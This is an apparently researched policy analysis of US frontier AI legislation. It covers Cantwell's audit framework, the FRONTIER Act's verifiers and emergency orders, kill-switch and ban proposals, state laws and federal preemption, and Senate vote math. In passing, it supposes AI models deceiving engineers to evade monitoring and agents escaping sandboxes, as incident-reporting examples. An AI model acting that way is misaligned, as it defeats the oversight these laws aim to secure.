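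The licensed verifier has the more important job of judging whether a very large developer's policy and safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its proposed tests and methods to the Commerce Department and show that it was independent of the AI industry. At least once every six months, it would report to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad report.

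After each report, the developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or intended to do about the verifier's recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to send a supplementary report within a week.

This schedule isn't tied to model releases. A verifier could finish its report in January, and the developer could launch a new model in March, months before the next report was due. The department could order an extra assessment, but it would have to know one was needed. Cantwell's audit would come at a more useful time, just before release, although the verifier would know more about the company from month to month.

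Under the bill, the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This discourages rubber-stamping, but it may also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable fault, because a long list would protect them if something went wrong.

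Lawsuits would put little added pressure on verifiers. The House text shields licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from willful misconduct. A utility that suffered only financial losses could not sue the verifier. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to become verifiers, since one disaster could otherwise bankrupt them, but it makes the quality of the department's licensing much more important.

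#### When is a risk "acceptable"?

The verifier's task depends on the bill's lenient definition of "acceptable" mitigation. A developer has done enough if its model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Suppose the model with the water utilities weakness would bring $5 billion in benefits, and the chance of an attack in the first six weeks is 5%. The expected damage is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. The benefits are 50 times as large, so the model would be acceptable under the bill. But under Hand's formula the developer would be negligent, because a delay costing $60 million would have prevented $100 million in expected damage.

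The results differ because Hand's formula applies to one precaution at a time, whereas the bill compares all of a model's benefits with its total catastrophic risk. Read literally, the definition would let a very useful model keep a dangerous weakness that the developer could remove cheaply. It also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who receives them. The developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, but a town left without clean water might never have used the model.

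The Commerce Department could correct some of this by telling verifiers, in its minimum requirements for assessments, to look for precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, but it would be safer to put that in the definition. A published performance standard would leave the verifier less to calculate, if NIST had a test good enough to support it.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could have applied to a test like OpenAI's in July. The secretary could also restrict only part of what a model does. In the water utilities case, an order might let the developer launch the model for ordinary customers but bar the model from writing code for industrial control systems until the weakness was fixed.

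The bill uses "imminent" more broadly than people usually do. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. The secretary could therefore argue that a model with a serious unfixed weakness poses a present risk, even if no attack is under way. A court might expect a more urgent threat, since the section is about emergencies.

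The process has two stages:

1. A provisional order can last up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger left no time. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.
2. A final order can last 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for further periods by making a new finding each time. The order must include written reasons and say what would end it.

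Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the secretary had issued a final one, so a developer could lose about six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the order was reasonable. The 72-hour limit in ARI's August blueprint may be too short to analyse a complicated model, but 45 days is a long time to let one official control a company's main product without ordinary court review.

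A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million per violation for each day it continued. A year of one violation would come to about 7% of the revenue of a developer earning $50 billion annually. People who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. For most other breaches, such as failing to report an incident, the maximum would be $1 million per violation per day.

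The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the administration could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on that ground. It would have had to state its basis for a provisional order and later defend the evidence at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. It could still have used export controls for other purposes, such as keeping a model from a foreign military.

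The emergency power would be the most useful part of the FRONTIER Act for Cantwell to borrow, because her framework leaves open what happens when testers find a new danger after release.

### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

Lori Trahan's November 19 revisions to the House plan would add an Office of AI Security and corrective orders, which direct a company to fix a particular fault. Under the July bill, a verifier could recommend a repair and the developer had to say what it intended to do, but it had no direct duty to make the repair. The Commerce Department could write rules on when correction was mandatory, though the bill's list of punishable violations doesn't mention those rules.

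The government's main remedy in July was therefore an emergency order, which is excessive for many problems. If a verifier found that the developer kept poor records of its agents' actions, for example, a corrective order could require better records without shutting down the model. For the water utilities weakness, a corrective order could set a deadline for the repair, and the government could still issue an emergency order if the developer missed it.

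An outline of another House bill, the SAFE AI Act, dates from the same day. According to Hashim and colleagues, the later draft addresses self-improvement directly. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't name self-improvement as a danger, but it would have developers and verifiers assess the risks of internal use, which could include a model training its successor.

In July, Sen. Warner's office announced an unrelated Senate bill also called the SAFE AI Act. It would have NIST lead testing to stop models from producing sexual images of children and of people who have not consented.

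### Shutdown powers and a ban

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded to the July break-in with a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. After consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take emergency action.

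Inspectors could test that ability in advance, but the bill would clash with the FRONTIER Act, which would let only the Commerce secretary restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To pass both, Congress would have to specify which department makes the final decision. A company facing an escaped agent should not have to wait for two departments to agree.

Senator Bernie Sanders has the most restrictive proposal. His September bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). "Superintelligence" usually means AI that greatly surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Cantwell would let a developer release a very capable model if it passed an audit, while Sanders would ban a superintelligent one regardless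 of its safeguards. To enforce the ban, regulators would need a test for superintelligence, preferably one that worked before a model was finished.

### The proposals compared

The table compares Cantwell's framework with the main alternatives. In Cantwell's row, the first four entries come from the Senate Commerce Committee release, and the possible penalties come from the committee aide who spoke to Roll Call.

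| Proposal | Who sets the rules | What is checked before release | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell framework | NIST, with other agencies | Whether the model meets the standards | An independent auditor | A model could not go on sale without the audit; the enforcing agency is unknown | Unknown; possibly civil or criminal |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Congress sets a duty of care; the rest is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The government, subject to challenge in court | Unknown |
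| Warner's July bill | Unknown; it creates a risk board at NIST | The model's weights and running details, from 21 days ahead | The NSA | Unknown | At least $100,000 a day |
| Warner's September bill | Unknown; it creates a safety board in the Commerce Department | The model, from 45 days ahead | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The Energy Department runs the tests, with no pass mark | How the system performs | The Energy Department | The law bars release if the developer doesn't take part | At least $1 million a day |
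| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Department sets minimums; developers write their own policies | No approval needed; the developer publishes its risk assessments by release | Yearly auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Up to $1 million a day for most breaches; up to $10 million a day, or prison, for defying an order |
| Trahan's November revisions | Unknown; they add an Office of AI Security | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; they add corrective orders | Unknown |

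## Would federal standards override state AI laws?

Congress could settle whether federal standards override state AI laws with a single clause, but Cantwell has not published one. Neither the Senate Commerce Committee's list of her six principles nor Roll Call's summary of the framework mentions preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The summary mentions states only to say that the federal government would help them protect critical infrastructure. A statement of principles can leave out preemption for many reasons, so the omission doesn't show whether she wants federal standards to override state laws.

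### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state can't enforce a law that Congress has validly displaced. This displacement, called preemption, is express when Congress writes it into a statute and implied when a court infers it.

An express preemption clause can set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and Washington State requires more than twice as much. Federal car safety standards work more like a ceiling. Once a federal standard covers one aspect of a car's performance, such as braking, a state can't enforce a different one.

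Courts find implied preemption when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for the states, as with radiation safety at nuclear plants. They also find it when a company can't obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law would obstruct the federal law's purpose.

If Congress enacted Cantwell's framework without a clause on state laws, courts would have to decide whether it overrode them, and their decision would be hard to predict. In 2000, the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit under local law over a Honda without an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. In 2009, it let a patient keep her award against a drug company, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the warning label she complained about. A developer whose model had passed Cantwell's audit would cite the Honda case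 to argue that NIST had chosen the right level of safety, while a state would cite the drug case to argue that federal approval was only a minimum.

### Cantwell's record on state law

In 2025, the House passed a budget bill in which Republicans had included a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws. At an event that June, Cantwell argued that 24 states had adopted AI laws the year before to "fill the gap while we are waiting for federal action" (Doyal, 2025, *Sen. Cantwell, AG Brown Warn Against Federal AI Moratorium*). Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, acknowledged at the same event that Congress could preempt state AI laws, but said it shouldn't while there were no federal protections.

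A later version of the bill tied the moratorium to $42 billion in federal broadband money, which states could receive only if they gave up their AI laws. Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced an amendment to remove the provision. Cantwell then introduced the same amendment with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*.

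The Senate was less united than the vote suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that negotiators had already tried a five-year version of the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after that compromise collapsed. A second attempt to preempt state laws, through the annual defense bill, failed later that year.

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from receiving some federal broadband funding. The order relied on these indirect measures because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

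Cantwell criticised the order's "overly broad preemption" the next day and called for a bipartisan national framework. She said the order would leave consumers "without any protection" from AI-powered fraud and deepfakes. That was an exaggeration, since a state law stays in force until a court strikes it down, but a legislature might well drop a bill to avoid losing money it needs.

In March 2026, the White House published its legislative recommendations, and Cantwell said she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works". AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) called this the first credible sign that bipartisan negotiations were possible, in part because she had been the lead Democratic negotiator on AI during both 2025 preemption attempts. She did not endorse any of the White House's specific provisions.

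Cantwell has opposed removing state laws when nothing would replace them. Her record doesn't show whether she would give them up for a strict federal standard, since the moratorium contained no such standard. Most of her examples in 2025 were about fraud and deepfakes, and states could keep their laws on those even if Congress took over the rules on catastrophic risk.

### What the frontier AI laws require

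California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws. AEI says these laws are built around transparency, safety policies and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The table draws on comparisons by the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
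|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |
| Published safety policy | Required of large developers | Required of large developers | Required of large developers |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | The same as California | Required every year |
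| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

The California law also lets members of the public report major incidents to the state (UC Davis Graduate School of Management, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). Illinois's yearly audit covers the developer's safety practices, and the bill had broad support in the legislature (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

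None of the three states requires an auditor to approve a model before its release. Cantwell's proposal would be stricter on that point, so a federal law based on it could add protection even if it displaced every state rule on audits. The states' fines are also small for the companies involved. California's maximum fine equals 0.02% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $5 billion.

The state laws also have a gap in incident reporting. Their definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require harm, such as an injury or loss of property, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. An agent that escaped a sandbox without causing harm might not count. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have counted some harmless incidents, but it left out deception. A federal law could therefore be stricter than state laws on one kind of incident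 and weaker on another.

### One developer under three kinds of clause

Suppose Congress requires an independent audit before release, as Cantwell proposes, but gives developers 30 days to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days and doesn't require an audit. The federal law takes effect on January 1, 2028. On March 1, a developer in San Francisco discovers that its new model has been deceiving engineers to get around their monitoring. Nobody is in immediate danger, so the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply.

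| Clause on state law | Incident discovered March 1, 2028 | Incident discovered March 1, 2031 | Audit before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Report to California by March 16 and to the federal agency by March 31 | The same | Required |
| Ceiling | Report to the federal agency by March 31 | The same | Required |
| Ceiling that expires after three years | Report to the federal agency by March 31 | Report to California by March 16 and to the federal agency by March 31 | Required while the federal rule lasts |

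If the federal standards are a floor, the developer has to meet the stricter rule on each duty. If they are a ceiling, California can't fine the developer for missing the state's earlier deadline, and officials may learn of the deception 15 days later. The federal audit is required in all three cases because a preemption clause limits only state law. When the three-year clause expires, California can enforce its deadline again unless it has repealed the law.

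The effect of the three-year clause also depends on when the federal standards are finished. If NIST took two years to write them, as it did with its AI Risk Management Framework, and the ceiling applied from the day the law took effect, state rules would be suspended for the first two of the three years without finished federal standards to replace them.

The Institute for Security and Technology warned of this gap in its critique of OpenAI's blueprint. Congress can displace state law quickly, but developing tests for loss of control and training enough assessors takes years. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying the ceiling on state rules until the NIST standards take effect.

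### The June draft and its revisions

The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would not have applied to laws on how people use or sell AI, or to general laws that cover all businesses, so an injured person could probably still have sued a developer for negligence.

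It can be hard to tell a law on development from a law on use. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of chatbots. A state could probably keep a rule on how companies offer them to the public. But if complying with the rule required developers to change how they train the model, a court might treat it as a rule on development and block it.

Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish "federalization" from preemption. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

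The federal reporting rule would have been weaker than those in New York and Illinois. It gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while those states allow three. CAISI, the federal office that would have licensed the auditors, would also have lost its authority after three years, and states would have regained their powers at that point.

By July, the draft had become the FRONTIER Act, with a federal reporting deadline of 72 hours, stricter than California's. The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas the bill covers, including risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office described this as matching preemption to the functions the federal law would take over.

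The word "new" could mean any duty the federal law doesn't contain, or only duties that states adopt after it passes. Under the second reading, Illinois could keep its yearly audit, but Michigan couldn't adopt the same requirement. A sentence naming the state laws that survive could prevent years of litigation over the word's meaning.

On November 19, Trahan announced that the clause would become "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. The wording will matter because "more protective" is open to interpretation. For example, a state rule requiring developers to publish more test results might protect the public by exposing weak safeguards, or endanger it by helping attackers. The SAFE AI Act,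 the other House draft from that time, would also set a floor.

### The case for a federal ceiling

The White House wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", so that companies have one national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones". It also argues that states should not undermine the national strategy for AI dominance or govern matters better suited to the federal government, according to the R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*.

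Some matters are better suited to the federal government. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully replicate the expertise, resources and access needed to test the most advanced systems. This is a good reason for federal testing of weapons risks, since states don't have the classified information that testing requires. It is a much weaker reason to stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety policies or protect whistleblowers.

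The administration has also defended preemption by citing "woke" laws in Democratic states. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026) gives the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act as examples. The Colorado law deals with discrimination by automated systems, so the complaint at least relates to the law's subject. The RAISE Act is mainly about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, which also worry many Republicans.

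Ted Cruz said a federal standard would have to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". The Senate draft he has been negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar would override state AI laws, according to Stan. If the draft contained little beyond its duty of care and the power to block unsafe models, developers could lose their state duties to publish safety policies and report incidents without gaining similar federal ones.

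Two days after Cantwell published her framework, Londono (2026) also argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, his review of it for the Cato Institute, that a federal AI framework could help consumers and industry, but only as "a unifying, preemptive statute". In his view, other digital technologies have shown that a patchwork of state laws is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Data privacy is an example, since Congress has never passed a general privacy law and about 20 states have written their own.

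Privacy law also shows the risk of waiting for Congress. If states had been unable to act, most of those 20 would have had no general privacy law. Cantwell's standards could fit Londono's preferred structure if they barred states from setting stricter ones, although a libertarian institute may still object to an audit before release.

### The case for a federal floor

Supporters of a floor mainly fear that Congress will set weak rules and then fail to update them. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake". In September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate to preserve states' right to add their own rules.

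In its earlier paper on federal legislation, ARI was more flexible. It wanted states to keep their full authority "unless and until Congress enacts and implements a truly strong federal framework". After that, it would still protect state laws from federal interference, except where national security is clearly involved, which for ARI means cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Those are most of the dangers on Cantwell's list, so the paper leaves room for Congress to bar stricter state rules on much of what her standards would cover, if those standards were strong and already in force.

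Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI offered a simpler test for the June draft: a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Congress could apply this test to each duty separately. In the San Francisco example, the federal law would pass on audits but fail on reporting. If Congress shortened the federal reporting deadline to 15 days, the law could pass on both, and California would then lose little if the federal standard were a ceiling.

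Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law. Someone can support every federal safety duty in a bill and still reasonably oppose the bill because of the state laws it would override.

States have also tested ideas before Congress considered them. CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals failed, while more modest ones became law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea, while Illinois kept its audit requirement. If Congress blocked the Illinois law now, it would lose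 a chance to see how mandatory audits work before requiring them nationwide.

### How costly is the patchwork?

The best-known estimate is that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, calculated the figure in November 2025. Broadband Breakfast notes that it depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

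About $561 billion of the total, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI. It isn't the cost to developers of complying with several laws, and most of it has little to do with frontier safety rules. Wagener also found that states had enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, but those bills cover AI of every kind. Only three states have enacted frontier AI laws.

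Those three state laws are similar and use the same threshold of computing power. CSIS found that the state bills and international approaches it compared share four main requirements: a safety policy, its publication, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks. OpenAI, which has to comply with the three laws, wrote in its *Frontier safety blueprint* that the states had begun developing "harmonized approaches". That is hard to reconcile with the White House's description of the rules as discordant.

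The main duties in California, New York and Illinois don't conflict, so a developer could meet them all with one program. The developer could write a single safety policy, report every serious incident within 72 hours (or 24 if lives were in danger), commission the yearly audit that Illinois requires, and tell California and New York that it had used an outside auditor. It would still have some extra paperwork, and its lawyers would have to check small differences in the definitions.

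If each state's law required five full-time compliance staff at $300,000 each, complying with three states' laws would cost a developer $4.5 million a year. That is 0.09% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion and 0.9% for one that earns $500 million. If all 50 states passed such laws and the developer could reuse none of its work, the cost would be $75 million, or 1.5% and 15% of revenue. The 50-state calculation is unrealistic while states copy each other, but the cost argument for a federal override becomes stronger if their laws diverge.

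States can reduce the duplication themselves. The California law lets a state agency designate a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to or stricter than the state's own. A developer that follows the designated rule then also meets California's reporting requirement. Congress could encourage this by having one federal office receive incident reports and forward them to the states, so a small company would file one form instead of several.

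The similarity between state laws also weakens the case against a federal ceiling, because a ceiling that copied their strictest duties would take little away from any state. But it could still stop states from responding to a danger that Congress hadn't foreseen. Many of the incidents that changed the debate happened in a single summer, and the California or Illinois legislature might react to the next one well before Congress does.

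The patchwork would be a much bigger problem for audits before release. Developers usually launch a model online for the whole country at once, and few could give up the California market. If three states each required approval from their own auditor, the last approval would effectively set the national release date. Three six-week audits done one after another would take 18 weeks, and one state could block a release nationwide even if the others wanted it.

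That is a good reason for Congress to override state pre-release audits, as long as the federal audit is already running and at least as strict as any state's. It doesn't justify overriding state rules on publication, incident reports or whistleblowers, which developers can follow in several states without delaying a release. A bill based on Cantwell's framework could therefore bar states from adding their own audit requirements but let them go beyond the federal rules on those other duties.

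## Can the proposal become law?

Cantwell's proposal has a better chance in the Congress that meets on January 3, 2027 than it had in October, because Democrats will control both chambers. They will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and either the signature of a president who prefers self-regulation or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

### The Senate talks

In early September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill with the most momentum, and they had left Cantwell out. That was a little odd, since she is the senior Democrat on the committee that Cruz chairs. Sources told Gold that no other AI safety bill stood a chance before 2027. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished draft. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to act before it adjourned and to favor "meaningful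 action over policy perfection".

Cruz described the goal narrowly, as legislation on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". His description omits loss of control and self-improvement, both on Cantwell's list, though the draft may have covered more. Cantwell posted her concerns on X on September 9. Two days later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed over how far the legislation should go.

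Other members wanted leaders to move faster. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to require testing (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The next day, Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

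By September 29, the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the two parties had not agreed on the bill. Any markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would therefore have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

Mark Warner had asked the Senate to pass his own testing bill by unanimous consent, which is faster than the usual process because it skips debate and a recorded vote, but which lets a single senator block the bill. Cruz objected, also on September 29. A senator can object because he opposes a bill or because he wants a committee to examine it first, so the objection doesn't show how many votes Warner's bill would have won.

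Cantwell published her framework eight days later. With the talks stuck and the election less than four weeks away, she lost little by offering principles instead of a bill. She could also wait to see who would control the committee before writing one.

### The election and the Commerce Committee

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote in a letter that they "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the Senate after winning in places such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

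Cantwell is the obvious candidate to chair the Commerce Committee because she is its senior Democrat and has chaired it before. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a guide to the new Senate by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the majority party chooses chairs through seniority, party rules and internal votes, and that seniority has historically counted most.

As chair, she would largely control the committee's agenda, but her power to investigate would be more limited. Under the committee's current rules, the chair generally needs the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena. With a Democratic majority, she could probably win a vote to subpoena test records from a few developers, which would be very useful for drafting a safety standard.

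Since publishing the framework, Cantwell has kept working with at least one Republican, Mike Rounds. On October 13, they wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Rounds leads the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, so he is a helpful ally on that part of the plan. But in the letter, the senators ask the administration to coordinate its own work, and signing it did not commit Rounds to mandatory standards.

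Cantwell does not appear to have introduced a bill based on the framework by early December. No frontier safety bill seems to have advanced in the lame-duck session, despite Cruz's hope for a markup. The House sponsors revised their drafts in November, but they were preparing for the next Congress as much as for this one. Every bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends in January, including the FRONTIER Act and Cantwell's February bill with Todd Young. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text within days, but the committees will have to start again.

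### The dispute over a new AI committee

A new committee could reduce Cantwell's influence just as she regains the chair. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported in September that Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, also asked Senate leaders for one. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, the committee would hold hearings on national security and study AI's effects on workers, children, elections and critical infrastructure.

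Hickenlooper took up the idea on November 19, in the letter in which he estimated the Democrats' majority. He asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to be majority leader, for a "day-one plan" for regulation. He wanted support for outside evaluators, protection against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold AI companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement. A ban would go further than the review and reporting that Cantwell asks for.

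Three days earlier, Gioino (2026) reported in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that Hickenlooper wanted to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. Private companies can't sell nuclear weapons at all. Cantwell's proposal is much closer to the rules for new airliners, which companies can sell once the government has certified the design.

Van Hollen replied with a different structure. His plan calls for a bipartisan joint committee, a stronger oversight role for existing committees, and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader by secret ballot on December 1, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen*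 (2026). ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) reports that Schumer and Van Hollen said afterwards that they were ready to work together.

Democrats agree more on the need to move quickly than on how to organize the work. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that they are debating the best way to set up guardrails quickly. Leaders of existing committees have reservations about a select committee, and Cruz opposes it. The leaders are probably wary because AI safety involves commerce, intelligence, defense, energy and criminal law, so each committee could lose some authority to a new one.

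The new committee's effect on Cantwell's plan would depend on its power over legislation. The Senate's Special Committee on Aging investigates and holds hearings but can't send bills to the full Senate. A similar AI committee could build support for her standards without delaying them. The Select Committee on Intelligence can write legislation, and an AI committee with that power might take over Cantwell's bill. It would need months to hire staff before it could make much progress on the bill.

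Creating either kind of committee would also take time, and could easily use up the first months of the new Congress. The Senate would have to pass a resolution, and opponents could insist on debating it. Van Hollen's joint committee would need the House's approval too.

### Drafting and the committee vote

Cantwell's next step is to turn the principles into legislation. The committee aide told Roll Call that there might be more than one bill. If she split the framework, one bill could put CAISI into statute and give it more money, which Republicans such as Young might well support. A second could contain the mandatory standards and the audit. The first bill could then pass even if the second failed. But Cantwell would have less to bargain with if Congress had already passed the popular part, and developers could say that a stronger CAISI made the audit unnecessary.

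The wording would also affect which committee gets the bill. The Senate normally refers a bill to one committee, based on the bill's main subject. A bill focused on NIST would almost certainly go to Commerce, while one focused on criminal penalties could go to Judiciary.

In committee, Cantwell would need a simple majority, so Democrats could approve the bill without any Republican votes. But committee approval would not guarantee a vote in the full Senate. In July 2024, when Cantwell last chaired the Commerce Committee, it approved the original version of her bill with Young. That bill had sponsors from both parties and made its standards voluntary, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired that winter.

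### Sixty votes in the Senate

After the committee vote, Schumer would have to find Senate floor time for the bill alongside a lot of other business. Jenner & Block lists four themes in the Democrats' early plans for the new Congress: oversight, costs, health care and the Iran war. Hickenlooper's letter was partly an attempt to put AI safety at the top of that list.

Schumer knows the subject, having organized a series of closed forums on AI in 2023 with Rounds, Young and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The group's 2024 roadmap left most of the lawmaking to the committees, and Congress passed no general law on AI safety. The members who have since worked with Cantwell are the group's two Republicans, Rounds and Young, which is perhaps encouraging for her.

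Senators can prolong debate on most bills until 60 of them vote to end it. The table shows how many Republicans Cantwell would need to end debate and to override a veto, if all 100 senators voted and every Democrat supported her. Fifty-six seats is Hickenlooper's upper estimate, and the other seat counts are for comparison.

| Democratic seats | Republicans needed to end debate | Republicans needed to override a veto |
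|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8 | 15 |
| 54 | 6 | 13 |
| 56 | 4 | 11 |

The proposal could win four Republican votes. Hawley already supports barring developers from releasing a system if they refuse federal testing, a stronger measure than most of his colleagues have endorsed. Young has twice sponsored a bill with Cantwell to strengthen CAISI. Neither has endorsed her audit, though, and senators who support testing might still oppose requiring systems to meet a pass mark.

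Cruz would be harder to win over, but the "independent judges" he wants are similar to Cantwell's independent auditors. A compromise might let private bodies do the judging while NIST wrote the standards. He would probably also expect the bill to preempt at least some state laws in return, and Cantwell could lose Democratic votes over each one she agreed to override.

She could lose votes on the left for other reasons. Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for certification of new models, criminal penalties and a new federal agency, according to Gold. Cantwell's audit resembles Khanna's certification, but people who want a dedicated regulator may find her reliance on NIST too cautious. She would need one more Republican vote for each Democratic senator who refused to end debate.

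Democrats have two ways around the 60-vote rule, and neither would help much. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but their provisions have to concern taxes or spending. Such a bill might fund CAISI but could hardly create safety standards. Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule by majority vote. That would let the bill pass the Senate, but the president could still veto it.

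### Does public opinion help?

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published the day after Cantwell's framework, found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. A Republican senator who voted for safety rules would therefore have little reason to fear a backlash from most voters at home.

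The poll measures concern about the pace of AI, not support for NIST standards or audits before release. A senator could respond to that concern by pointing to the White House accord or to a weaker bill. A popular measure can still fail to get 60 votes. In 2013 polls, around 90% of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a bill to expand the checks failed in the Senate with 54 votes.

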